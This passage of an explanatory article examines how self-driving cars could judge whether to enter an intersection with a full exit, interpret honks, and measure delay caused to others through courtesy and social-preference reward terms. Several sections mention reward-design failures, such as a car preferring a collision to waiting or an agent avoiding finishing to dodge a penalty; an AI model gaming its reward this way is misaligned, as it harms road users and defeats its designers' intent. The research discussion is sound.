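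The car needs to account for how much the remaining green time could vary, as well as its average. In the earlier example, 4 seconds of green remained and *p* was about 0.02. Suppose instead that the remaining time is equally likely to be 0, 4 or 8 seconds. The average is still 4, but *p* is now the average of about 0.5, 0.02 and almost zero, which is about 0.17 and well above the threshold. Having 8 seconds instead of 4 lowers the risk by only about 0.02, which is too little to offset the increase of about 0.48 when no time remains.

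On a fixed-timer signal, a company whose cars pass every day could record how long the green lasts. A pedestrian countdown may also show how much green time is left. At an actuated signal, the recorded times vary, so the car has to average over their range.

### Turning across oncoming traffic

A car turning left in the United States needs a gap in the oncoming traffic and exit space at the same time. Traffic engineers call the shortest gap that drivers will accept the *critical headway*. Sasahara explains that it is hard to measure because drivers tolerate different amounts of risk. It also varies by place. At Louisiana stop signs, where drivers make a similar judgement, Rahman and colleagues estimated values between 7.1 and 10.1 seconds, well above the handbook's defaults.

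If no gap comes, the driver can often finish the turn at the end of the yellow, once the oncoming cars have stopped. The handbook allows for two of these "sneakers" in each signal cycle. A third car waiting inside the intersection might still be there when the cross traffic gets its green. It would then block that traffic because it had found no gap, even if its exit was clear.

Suppose the car expects two usable gaps before its green ends, plus one more chance at the end of the yellow, and that the exit lane is full 30% of the time. A full lane tends to stay full, especially if the next light on that street is red, so the three chances are not independent. If the lane doesn't change during those few seconds, all three fail together and *p* is 0.3. Treating them as independent would understate *p* as 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, which is low enough for the car to enter.

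Waiting behind the line may also cause more delay when the car is turning than when it is going straight on. If the road has a single approach lane, the turning car holds up everyone behind it. If this raises *W* from 40 to 120 vehicle-seconds, the threshold rises to 0.2, so the car should accept more risk than before, but still not a risk of 0.3.

### What researchers have tested

Most published research on learned intersection driving concerns collisions at crossings without traffic lights. In Isele and colleagues' experiments, the car received +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. Ignoring discounting, a car that maximised this reward would accept a collision risk of up to about 4.5% to save ten seconds. But the penalty for waiting is the same in the middle of the intersection as behind the line, so the car would have no reason to avoid being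 stranded.

Isele and colleagues measured how long other vehicles spent braking, as a sign of how disruptive the car was, but didn't include it in the reward. In their hardest scenario, a busy six-lane road, the learned wait-or-go policy got across in 98% of trials and the hand-written rule in 39%. Other vehicles braked for an average of 1.98 seconds with the learned policy and 1.65 seconds with the rule. None of their five main scenarios was about a full exit.

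*Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning* (Tram, Jansson and colleagues, 2018) tested whether memory helps a simulated car cross an intersection with up to four other cars, whose drivers might yield, slow down or drive straight through. A network that kept track of recent observations collided in 0.85% of trials, compared with 1.75% for one without memory. Memory should also help a car judge whether there will be room beyond the intersection, because a queue that stopped a second ago looks the same in a single snapshot as one that has been standing for a minute. The reward covered collisions, jerky driving and the time taken, but not blocking the intersection.

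In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) describe how a badly balanced reward can make a car so reluctant to wait that it hits an obstacle, because waiting behind it indefinitely would be penalised more heavily than the collision. Their reward reduced collisions by 21% on average at intersections without traffic lights. They also chose not to penalise a car for running out of time, since waiting is sometimes necessary. That choice would suit a car waiting at the stop line because its exit is full. However, their traffic-rule term leaves out the more complex rules and social norms.

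The broader review *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that rewards for intersection driving commonly reflect success, speed of passage, collisions and how closely the car follows its path. Some also penalise running a red light or crossing a solid line. Researchers sometimes give the car the position of the exit, but the position alone doesn't show how much room is there.

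No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a car to decide whether to enter an intersection when the exit is full, although companies may have done this privately. Several come close. One scenario in *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a set of driving tests, requires the car to get through a T-intersection "without blocking", but its description doesn't mention exit space. *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to queues that spill back from one intersection to the next, but the learning programs control the traffic lights rather than the cars. In *Link-Based Multimodal Traffic Dynamics Model in Continuous-Time Framework*, traffic spills into the intersection whenever demand exceeds what the exit road can take, so drivers can't choose to wait.

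A proper test would have to vary the exit space and the timing of the queue. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that when a car drives through a green light without needing to adjust its speed, it may be driving well or recklessly, and the test doesn't show which. Similarly, a car that never checks for room will pass a test in which the exit is clear. They also tested eight openly available driving systems and found that most behaved inconsistently, so passing a difficult test did not guarantee passing an easier one. A car that correctly waits when the exit is half a metre too short might still enter when there is no room at all.

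## What a honk tells the car

When a car misjudges the queue and gets stuck, someone may honk. To learn from the honk, the car has to detect the sound, find the vehicle it came from, decide which vehicle it was meant for, and tell a complaint from a warning or a greeting. Human drivers do this in about a second and sometimes get it wrong.

### Hearing a horn

*Listening for Sirens* (2018) opens by calling self-driving cars "largely deaf". Since then, companies have added microphones, mainly to detect sirens. Waymo (2026) says the audio receivers around the sensor dome of its newest cars detect emergency vehicles and railroad crossings, and work out where a siren is coming from. The company's help page, *Cameras inside the car*, also says the outside microphones are used to detect sirens. Even if the microphones can pick up a horn, the software may not use the sound.

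*Listening for Sirens* describes software designed to detect horns as well as sirens. It turns a stereo recording into an image showing how loud each pitch is at each moment. A neural network picks out the part of the image that belongs to a horn or siren and identifies which it is. A second network then compares the cleaned-up left and right channels to estimate where the sound is coming from.

Networks like these need recordings to learn from. Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* that human drivers use horns, shouts and sirens to work out what others intend, yet large driving datasets rarely include sound. There are collections of horn sounds. *A holistic perception system of internal and external monitoring* (2025) cites one, Hornbase, which covers car horns in different scenarios and positions. But a car can learn from such a collection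 only what a horn sounds like. To learn what drivers honk about, it would also need recordings of the surrounding traffic.

### Finding the driver

A car can estimate where a sound came from because it reaches some microphones before others. For two microphones side by side, the delay between them is

$$\Delta t = \frac{d \sin\theta}{c}$$

where *d* is the distance between the microphones, *θ* is the angle of the sound from straight ahead, and *c* is the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second. If the microphones are 1.5 metres apart, a horn directly to one side reaches the nearer one 4.4 milliseconds early. A horn straight ahead reaches both at once, but so does one straight behind. To tell them apart by timing, the car needs at least one more microphone further forward or back.

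A car's body also gets in the way of sound reaching microphones mounted around it. In *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving*, Seegert, Taupitz and colleagues (2026) worked out the positions and timing of eight microphones on a full-size car by bursting balloons around it. They located each balloon with lidar and recorded the bang on every microphone, giving less weight to those in the car's acoustic shadow, where the timing was less reliable. A dozen bursts were enough to calibrate the microphones, which could then follow a moving sound to within a few degrees.

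The accuracy the car needs depends on which drivers it has to tell apart. Suppose it is stranded facing east, with northbound drivers waiting on its right and eastbound drivers waiting behind it. The two groups are about 90 degrees apart, so even a rough estimate shows which one a honk came from. But two northbound drivers side by side, 10 metres away and 3.5 metres apart, are only about 20 degrees apart from the car's position. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving*, used two microphones to locate sirens 10 to 50 metres away, with a median error of 9.6 degrees. If the car's errors were similar, and equally likely in either direction, it would pick the right driver of the two about three times in four.

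Distance is harder to estimate. The same siren system had a median distance error of 9.3 metres, which is more than the space one queueing car takes up, so it could easily confuse the driver directly behind with the next one back. Most honks are also much shorter than a siren, so they give the car less sound to work with.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded sound together with lidar and showed in *AcousticBEV* that microphones on a car can locate nearby moving vehicles by direction and distance. In a blocked intersection, however, the vehicles that matter are standing still. The car can already see most of them, so it mainly needs to match the honk to one of them. The type of horn might help. *AClassiHonk* (2024) describes a system that sorts honks by the type of vehicle that made them. If a truck honked and there is only one truck to the south, the car can easily match the honk to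 that truck.

### Whom the honk is for

Even when the car knows who honked, it may not know who it was meant for. The driver behind may be honking at the car, at the vehicle in front of it, or at a cyclist the car can't see. A honk from the side could be meant for the stranded car or for a northbound driver who was slow to notice the green light.

The honk may also come from someone other than the driver most directly affected. Jann and Coutts (2017), in *Social Status and Peer-Punishment*, had a car block a one-way street in Zurich until somebody honked. In 10 of the 106 trials they analysed, the honk came from a vehicle further back. They couldn't hear the honk on a few of the videos, so they used the times noted by observers on the street.

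The timing of a honk gives the self-driving car some evidence of what the honk is about. In an earlier experiment in Bern, researchers kept a car still at a green light and timed the first honk from the driver behind. Jann and Coutts's record of the timings, published as a supplement to the study, shows that the earliest honk came two seconds after the light changed and that only about 5% of drivers had honked by three seconds. A honk half a second after the light changes is therefore probably about something other than a slow start, at least in Bern. A honk after eight seconds is probably for the self-driving car if it is first in line. If it is third in line and the first vehicle hasn't moved, the honk is more likely to be for that vehicle.

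### Reproach, warning or greeting

Dong, Liu and colleagues sort honks into three broad kinds in *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (2024). Some serve a purpose in traffic, such as warning a pedestrian or prompting a driver who hasn't moved on green. Some express anger or complaint, and others are social, such as a greeting or thanks. A single honk can be more than one of these, and a honk meant to prompt a driver often sounds the same as an angry one.

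The length of a honk is a weak clue to its urgency. In *Sounds of the self-driving car* (2016), Waymo described teaching its cars to give two short, quiet pips to a vehicle slowly reversing towards them and one long, loud honk in more urgent situations. A listening car could use the same distinction, but it would still confuse an urgent warning with a furious complaint, since both tend to be long and loud.

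Waymo's method for teaching its cars to honk could also help them learn to interpret honks. At first the cars played their honks only inside the cabin, and a test driver noted whether each one was appropriate. A test driver could also label honks from other drivers, noting whether each was meant for the car and what it seemed to mean, though each label would still be one person's guess about a stranger's intentions.

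What a honk tells the car also depends on where the car is. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, honking is very common in India, Italy and Vietnam, uncommon in the United States outside big cities such as New York, and very uncommon in Switzerland, where the law allows it only as a warning. The comparison draws partly on blogs and expert opinion, so it is a rough guide. It also gives little information about what drivers do when a car is in their way. In Bern, Switzerland, for example, about 80% of drivers stuck behind the stationary car honked within twelve seconds.

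Some honks come from software rather than a person. In August 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces*, Waymo taxis kept San Francisco residents awake by honking at one another in a car park. The software sounded the horn whenever another car reversed too close, which Waymo hadn't expected to happen so often in its own car park. The company changed the software to reduce the noise. A car that treated every honk as a complaint about its driving would have learned from these honks that ordinary parking was a mistake.

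### Blocking drivers on purpose

Psychologists have studied honking since the 1960s by having a car block other drivers and timing their reactions. In the original experiment, from 1968, Anthony Doob and Alan Gross had either a new luxury car or an older car stop at a red light and stay there after the light turned green. The car moved off after 15 seconds, or once the driver behind had honked twice. Kaswell (2017), in *Honking, Without and With a Rifle*, quotes their results. At the older car, 47% of drivers honked twice, compared with 19% at the luxury car. Of the drivers who honked at least once, 56% honked again at the older car and 39% at the luxury car, a difference too small to be significant. These figures imply that about 84% of drivers honked at least once at the older car and about 49% at the luxury car. Drivers also honked sooner at the older car.

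The passage Kaswell quotes gives the number of drivers in the experiment as 82 (26 women and 56 men), but Jann (2002) gives 74 in *Driver Aggression as a Function of Status Concurrence*. Jann doesn't explain the smaller number, which may leave out trials that Doob and Gross couldn't use.

Doob and Gross also asked people what they would do, and more of them expected to honk at the expensive car. PsyBlog's *The Honking Experiment* got a similar answer from its readers. A company that surveyed people about what makes them honk at its cars could therefore get the answer backwards.

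Later experiments didn't settle whether drivers are more patient with expensive cars. *Honking at the Intersection* (Deaux, 1971) found an effect similar to Doob and Gross's, but according to Jann it wasn't statistically significant. Deaux also suggested that stereotypes about women drivers would make people more willing to honk at a woman. In Australia, Bochner's *Inhibition of horn-sounding as a function of frustrator's status and sex* tested 30 drivers and found that status had no effect and that they were slower to honk at women. When Lawrence Chase and Norbert Mills repeated the experiment in the United States in 1973, drivers honked sooner at the expensive car, the opposite of Doob and Gross's result.

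In Germany, Andreas Diekmann and colleagues studied how honking varied with the honking driver's own car. They used one lower-middle-class car for every trial and recorded what the 57 drivers behind it were driving. In general, drivers of more expensive cars honked sooner, although those in the cheapest cars were quick to honk too.

Jann and Coutts proposed that honking depends on the difference in status between the two cars. They tested this in Bern in 1995, using an Audi A6 and an older Volkswagen Golf to block the road, and in Zurich in 2005, using a BMW and another Golf. They sorted the cars of the drivers behind into lower, middle and higher status. With each step of difference in status, a driver who hadn't yet honked was about 40% more likely to do so at any given moment in Bern, and about 45% more likely in Zurich. In Zurich, drivers honked at about half the rate when a woman was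 driving the blocking car.

The effect could be large. In the model fitted to the Zurich data, only about 20% of drivers of high-status cars honk at another high-status car within ten seconds, compared with more than 60% of drivers of low-status cars. But the data don't clearly show whether the effect is stronger when the blocking car is the more expensive one. The Bern experiment used the Audi on one Saturday and the Golf on the next, and the weather was nicer on the first.

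Weather matters because heat makes people honk. Kenrick and MacFarlane's *Ambient temperature and horn honking* (1986) tested how drivers in Phoenix reacted to a car stopped at a green light in spring and summer, and found that honking rose steadily with temperature. The car, a Datsun 200SX, stayed still for the whole twelve-second green light, according to Improbable Research's *Car Horn Honking Studies (part 1)* (2016).

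If Jann and Coutts are right, the earlier experiments may have had different results because the drivers behind had different kinds of cars. Drivers in a wealthy area would honk faster at a cheap car blocking them, as Doob and Gross found, while drivers in a poorer area would honk faster at an expensive one, as Chase and Mills found. Nobody can check this because the earlier American studies didn't record what cars the drivers behind had.

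Whichever explanation is right, a company counting honks could see the number change if it switched from an expensive car model to a cheaper one, or if summer came, even though its cars drove exactly as before.

### The same view from behind

Jann and Coutts treat the honk as a sanction, which they call "peer punishment", for breaking the norm of keeping the road clear when possible. They argue that drivers have good reason to enforce this norm, since honking takes little effort and the driver who honks gets most of the benefit if the blocking car moves. But they also note that drivers often honk just to get the car moving, and that this motive is hard to separate from anger.

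In these experiments, the blocking car stayed still on a green light when it should have gone. To drivers behind, a self-driving car that correctly waits for space beyond the intersection can look the same. If it waited twelve seconds after the light turned green, and drivers behind it reacted as they did in Bern, about 80% would honk, even though the car was right to wait.

That figure is probably too high for many real intersections. In the experiments, drivers had no good reason to think the car had to wait. A driver who could see a full exit lane might be more patient, and a truck driver sitting high up could often see over the car in front. Short waits would also draw few honks. If the car paused for two or three seconds to see whether the queue was moving, as in the earlier stop-line example, only about one Bern driver in twenty would have honked by then.

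None of these experiments measured how often cross traffic honks at a stranded car, though those honks would be the most useful to learn from. A researcher could measure this without blocking anyone by filming a busy intersection with sound and noting which drivers honked at cars stuck inside it.

### How far to believe a honk

Since a waiting car and a stranded car can both draw honks, the car needs to know how often each happens. Suppose it is stranded in 5% of the light cycles in which it reaches an intersection. It hears at least one honk in 60% of those cycles and in 15% of the rest. (These figures are invented.) Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with how well the evidence fits it, gives the chance that the car was stranded when it hears a honk:

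$$P(\text{stranded} \mid \text{honk}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.15} \approx 0.17$$

Honks are four times as common in cycles when the car is stranded, but those cycles are so rare that about five honks in six would come when it wasn't. The 15% is plausible where exits are often full. If the exit were full on one green in five, the car waited each time, and drivers behind honked during 80% of those waits, waiting alone would produce honks in 16% of cycles.

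Knowing the direction of the honk changes the answer considerably. Suppose that when the car is stranded, it hears a honk from the side in 50% of cycles and only from behind in another 10%. When it isn't stranded, the figures are 2% and 13%. Over 2,000 cycles, this gives:

| What the car hears | Cycles when stranded | Cycles when not stranded | Chance it was stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No honk | 40 | 1,615 | 2% |
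| A honk only from behind | 10 | 247 | 4% |
| A honk from the side | 50 | 38 | 57% |

Before any honk, the car has a 5% chance of being stranded. A honk from behind lowers this slightly, because drivers mostly honk from behind when the car is waiting at the line. A honk from the side raises it to 57%. If the microphones confused the two directions in one honk out of ten, a honk from the side would raise it only to about 44%, because honks from behind are so common that even a small error rate would make many of them seem to come from the side.

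A second honk may add almost no evidence, because two drivers in the same queue can see the same green light and the same stationary car, and the second may be joining in with the first. If the car treated the two honks as independent, it would apply the fourfold difference twice, and the second honk would raise its estimate of the chance of being stranded from 17% to about 46%. That estimate would be too high if the second driver was only joining in.

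The calculation also has to change from place to place. In a city where the car hears a honk in 45% of ordinary cycles, a honk would raise the chance of being stranded from 5% to less than 7%, if the other figures stayed the same.

The car rarely needs a honk to detect that it is stranded, because its map shows that it is inside the intersection and its cameras show whether it is moving. The calculation matters more to an engineer who wants to find blocked intersections by searching old recordings for honks, or to train the car by penalising honks. A honk from the side can still show the car that another driver minds. Cross traffic can sometimes steer around a stopped car without much trouble, as the Atlanta videos showed, but a long honk from the side suggests that this time it can't.

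### A car with no driver

No published experiment appears to have compared how people honk at cars with and without a driver. Older research gives some reason to expect a difference. Turner, Layton and Simons (1975), in *Naturalistic Studies of Aggressive Behavior*, tested 92 male drivers at a traffic light and found that how often they honked depended partly on whether they could see the person blocking them, and a driverless car has no driver to see.

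A driverless taxi is also easy to recognise, much like a learner's car. *What's worse than a new driver?* (ncbi rofl, 2010) describes a Japanese experiment in which drivers waited longer before honking at a car with a beginner's sticker, perhaps because they expected a beginner to be slow. But *Higher Status People Are Meaner Drivers* (Association for Psychological Science) describes experiments in which people drove much closer behind cars with learner stickers than behind identical cars without them. So drivers might honk less at a driverless taxi but still drive close behind it.

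Another possibility is that people take advantage of a car they know to be cautious. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this with an online game in which a human player and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took, so they could earn more by pushing onto the bridge first and making the self-driving car back off.

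Each person played 20 rounds. For 18 players, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a crash. Around 15% of players never bullied it, but those who did tended to continue once they found it would give way. One player said they used the car's tendency to reverse so that they could finish faster.

For the other 37 players, the car punished bullying in the next round. The researchers wanted a punishment that would hurt the bully without costing the car more than necessary, which they called a *Stackelberg punishment*:

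$$\max_{\pi_A} V_A(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_B(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \le \theta$$

Here π_A is the car's policy, M(π_A) is the human's best response to it, and V_A and V_B are the expected rewards of the car and the human. The car chooses the policy that gives it the highest expected reward while keeping the human's at or below a limit, θ, which Cooper and colleagues set at two cents. In the simplified version of the game they used for the calculation, the car then blocked the bridge for 18 seconds before driving on. Blocking it forever would have been the harshest punishment, but the car would never have got across either.

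Most players who met the punishing car stopped bullying it after a few rounds. The car honked while a player was bullying it and throughout the round in which it punished the player. Cooper and colleagues say that without the honking, players didn't understand why the car was behaving that way. Because the honking and the punishment came together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though players' comments suggest that the punishment mattered more.

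Something similar could happen at a stop line. If a robotaxi moved forward whenever someone behind it honked, drivers could learn to honk to make it move, even when they could see that the exit was full. A honk would then no longer show that the car had done anything wrong. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) gives some evidence that people adapt like this. All the participants who noticed that automated cars drove differently changed their own driving, some by speeding up to get in front and others by keeping further away.

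Punishing the driver behind for honking would be a poor solution. A robotaxi that waited longer after each honk would also delay everyone else in the queue, most of whom would have done nothing wrong. In the bridge game, the punishment fell only on the player who had bullied the car, and that player met the same car again in the next round. On a real street, a driver may never see the same robotaxi twice. But every car in a fleet can run the same software, so a driver who got one to move by honking could expect honking to work on the next.

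## Measuring the delay a car causes others

The delay a car causes other people is a steadier measure of its driving than the number of honks it gets, and it includes the time lost by people who don't honk. But nobody can measure this delay directly, because it depends on what would have happened if the car had done something else.

### Entering compared with waiting

At a stop line, the natural comparison is between entering and waiting. The delay a car causes by entering is the sum, over all other road users, of each one's travel time if the car enters minus their travel time if it had waited:

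$$D = \sum_{j} \left( t_j^{\text{enter}} - t_j^{\text{wait}} \right)$$

Here *j* stands for each of the other road users in turn, so the sum leaves out the car's own time. The sum can be negative, for instance when the car crosses cleanly and the drivers behind it catch a green light they would otherwise have missed.

Suppose the car gets stranded and blocks 20 crossing vehicles for the first 30 seconds of their green. If each loses 30 seconds, the delay is 600 vehicle-seconds, the figure used earlier to work out when the car should enter. (All these numbers are invented.)

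Each vehicle loses exactly 30 seconds only if the green lasts long enough for all of them to get through. Say the 20 vehicles stand in two lanes of ten and leave at the standard American rate, one every 1.9 seconds per lane after 2 seconds lost at the start. Each lane then needs 21 seconds to clear. A 60-second green leaves 30 seconds after the car has gone, so everyone gets through and the total delay is 600 seconds. A 40-second green leaves only 10 seconds, enough for four vehicles per lane, and the other twelve have to wait for the next green. If that comes 90 seconds after the first, they lose about 82 seconds each, and the total rises to about 1,230 seconds. Another 20 vehicles that arrive during the red, whose drivers never saw the car, would queue behind those twelve and lose about 11 seconds each, adding roughly 230 seconds more.

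Counting vehicles also treats a full bus like a car with one person in it. A half-minute delay to a bus carrying 40 people adds up to 1,200 person-seconds, twice as much as the same delay to 20 cars with only a driver in each. Counting people would also include pedestrians, whom a total of vehicle-seconds leaves out.

### A penalty for inconvenience

Measuring delay changes nothing unless the car's objective includes it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, wanted to correct a problem that better planning had created. Older self-driving cars predicted what people would do and stayed out of their way. Newer ones took into account how people would react to them, and had started cutting people off and inching forward at intersections to go first. Sun and colleagues' car minimises its own cost plus a courtesy term:

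$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

*C*<sub>self</sub> covers the car's own safety, speed and comfort. *C*<sub>H</sub> is the cost to one human driver, and the "alt" version is the lowest cost that driver could have had in an alternative situation. The weight λ sets how much the difference between these two costs counts in the car's decisions. The car gets no credit for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative, because people mind losses more than they value gains.

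Sun and colleagues tried three baselines for comparison: the car isn't there, the car does everything it can to help the human, or the car carries on as it was. The choice mattered when a simulated human was turning right and the car was coming from the left. The car gave way under the first two baselines but went first under the third, because a car that kept its speed would have made the human slow down anyway.

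The third alternative would work badly when the exit is full. If the car is already rolling towards the intersection, carrying on means blocking it. The crossing drivers then lose as much time in the alternative as in reality, so the car receives no penalty. Comparing entering with waiting avoids this problem.

In simulated lane changes, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap, and if the human was going fast enough, the car merged behind instead of in front. In a left turn, the courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection until an oncoming human had passed. That was considerate to the oncoming driver, but the car could have blocked the cross street if the light had changed while it waited. The planner computed only one second ahead, so it couldn't have accounted for a delay that occurs twenty seconds after the car crosses the stop line.

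Some evidence suggests that people drive courteously too. Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes recorded on a Californian highway and used 100 of them to fit two models of what the drivers seemed to be minimising, one with a courtesy term and one without. On the remaining 53, the model with the courtesy term produced paths closer to the real ones.

The effect of a courtesy term depends heavily on which drivers it counts. A later paper, *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021), measures discourtesy as the square of how far the following driver's speed falls below the speed limit. That suits an open road. At a stop line, the penalty would build up for as long as the car waited with someone behind it, and the crossing drivers wouldn't count, so the car would have a reason to block them.

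### Selfishness as an angle

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*. It describes how much a person cares about others with a single angle, φ:

$$g = \cos\varphi \cdot r_{\text{own}} + \sin\varphi \cdot r_{\text{other}}$$

At 0° only the driver's own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other person's does. A driver at −45° is competitive and wants a larger reward than the other person.

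Suppose a car's reward is minus the time lost, and that waiting delays it by 40 seconds while getting stranded delays the others by a total of 600 vehicle-seconds. If the car is certain to get stranded by entering the intersection, it will wait if 600 sin φ is greater than 40 cos φ. This is true for any angle φ above about 4°, so almost any concern for others is enough to make it wait. If the chance of getting stranded is only 10%, the angle has to be above about 34°.

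This works only if the formula adds up the other drivers' losses. If it averaged them over the 20 drivers instead, the loss would be 30 seconds, less than the 40 the car would lose by waiting, so a car at 45° would go ahead and block them. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), which is about choosing routes, uses averages in a formula whose weights can make a car selfish, social, altruistic or malicious. In a city with 1,000 other drivers, 600 vehicle-seconds of delay would raise such an average by only 0.6 seconds, too little to outweigh the car's own 40.

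Schwarting and colleagues mainly used the angle for prediction. On 92 recorded highway merges, estimating each driver's angle during the merge reduced the error in predicting their paths by 25%, compared with a method that treated other cars as moving obstacles. Assuming that everyone was selfish reduced it by only 5%. One driver's estimated angle changed within seconds as the driver first refused to leave a gap, then dropped back to let the other car in, then closed up again. A car stuck in an intersection could use such estimates to judge whether a driver in the next lane will let it out, but they don't show how much delay a more considerate car would save.

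*Intersection Coordination of Mixed Autonomous and Human Vehicles with Heterogeneous Social Preferences*, by Buckman, Pierson and colleagues, measured waiting time in a simulation. A central computer assigned turns to cross in order of arrival, then swapped two neighbours in the queue if both preferred it, given the angles representing their social preferences. The average wait was 5.25 seconds without swaps. With swaps, it fell to 4.94 seconds when every vehicle was selfish and 4.07 seconds when every vehicle was at 45°. But swapping made human drivers wait longer. The computer had no information about which way they would turn and had to reserve the whole intersection for them, so it tended to let the self-driving cars go first.

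Other researchers have put social preferences into a learning car's reward. In *Towards Socially Responsive Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave a car an adjustable "coordination tendency" at an intersection without traffic lights. In *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, Tong, Wen and colleagues (2023) calculated social value orientation as an angle from the movements of two cars. They divided each car's speed by its distance from the point where the paths cross, then took the angle whose tangent is the other car's result divided by the car's own. They penalised the learning car when its angle differed from that of human drivers in recordings. The calculation makes sense while both cars are approaching, but in a blocked intersection both speeds are zero, so it divides zero by zero.

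### Penalties for side effects

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, started from a more general worry, that a machine given an incomplete goal will damage whatever the goal leaves out. Their remedy adds a share of other agents' expected rewards to the machine's own:

$$r = \alpha_1 r_1 + \sum_{i} \alpha_i \, \mathbb{E}[r_i]$$

They call the weights α "caring coefficients". In one test, two simulated agents each needed the only key to a factory. A selfish first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. With a small caring coefficient, the first agent returned the key, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the other's by 90. Its behavior changed at a coefficient of 1/90, the ratio of its loss to the other's gain, just as the stop-line car's decision changed at 40/600. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent let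 the other go first, which swapped their scores and left the total the same.

This formula counts other agents' losses at every step. Another version counts them only once the agent has finished, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent might then avoid finishing. If the penalty for delaying others came only when a car left the intersection, the car could have a reason to stay there.

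Caring about one party can also hurt another. In another of their examples, an agent that cared a great deal about a neighbour's garden built a fence round it, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues' car was very courteous to one human, it backed up to block the car behind so that the human could pass undisturbed. They point out that being courteous to everyone becomes difficult when there are many people on the road. At a full exit, the driver behind wants the car to go and the crossing drivers want it to stay, so a car that considered only one side could easily make the wrong decision.

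### Simulating the city without one car

Since 2025, the work closest to measuring delay to others has been about choosing routes. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, simulated a day's traffic, then reran it with one self-driving car removed. The change in everyone else's travel time became part of that car's reward. In a toy network with two routes, one of the learning methods they tried cut the average trip from about 66 seconds to 58 for self-driving cars and from 65 to 51 for human drivers.

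That version passed each driver's lost time through a function that levels off, so that extreme values wouldn't dominate. If the times are in seconds, a driver who loses 3 seconds counts almost as much as one who loses 30. At an intersection, such a penalty would depend mostly on how many drivers the car delayed and very little on how long it delayed them.

The next version, by Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, uses the plain sum:

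$$r_i = -e_i - \beta \sum_{j \neq i} \left( e_j - e_j^{-i} \right)$$

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the car's own travel time, *e*<sub>j</sub> is another vehicle's, and the superscript −*i* marks the run without the car. In a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 40% of vehicles self-driving, selfish cars lengthened human drivers' trips by 1.7%. With β at 0.1, the increase was 1.1%, and the self-driving cars' own trips did not get longer. With β at 0.5, human drivers did even better, but traffic as a whole did worse.

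The improvement took about four million extra simulations, one for each self-driving car on each of 10,000 simulated days. Applying the social reward to only the 40% of cars with the most influence on traffic cut this to about 2.5 million, with slightly less benefit. When only the most influential 10% got the social reward, the selfish cars gained about 4%, but the cars with the social reward were slightly slower than the human drivers they had replaced, so a taxi company might hesitate to offer them to passengers.

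Studying a stop-line decision would take only two runs, one in which the car enters the intersection and one in which it waits. Each could also be compared with a third run without the car, but the answer would be the same because the times without the car cancel out.

No published work has yet applied this to a full exit, and concern for others is still unusual in driving research. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* found that most learning systems optimise for completing the task, with no separate check on rules. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls planning that accounts for fairness and courtesy a key frontier.

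### The history that didn't happen

On a real street, the car can't both enter the intersection and wait behind the line during the same green light. It can measure the delay to others only for the choice it makes, and has to estimate what the delay would have been had it chosen differently.

The delay to crossing drivers is easy to estimate roughly. In a normal queue, the fourth driver starts about 6 seconds after the light turns green. If the fourth driver starts after 36 seconds because the car was in the way, that driver has probably lost about 30 seconds.

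Learning from past crossings is riskier, because the car chose when to enter. Suppose it faced 1,000 long queues. It entered 800 times, when the queue was moving well, and got stranded 8 times. It waited the other 200 times because the queue looked stuck. If each stranding delayed others by 600 vehicle-seconds, the average delay was 6 vehicle-seconds per entry, which makes entering look almost harmless. If the car had also entered the other 200 times and been stranded in half of them, the average for those 200 entries would have been 300 vehicle-seconds. A learning program has to compare situations that looked alike from the stop line, or it will learn that long queues are safe to follow.

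Simulation avoids this problem because it can run both choices from the same starting point, as Psarou and colleagues did in 2025 by keeping random events the same in both runs. But the accuracy of the result depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are. Some drivers in the Atlanta videos steered around a stopped car, and if simulated drivers never do this, the simulation will exaggerate the delay.

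### Delay the car can't see

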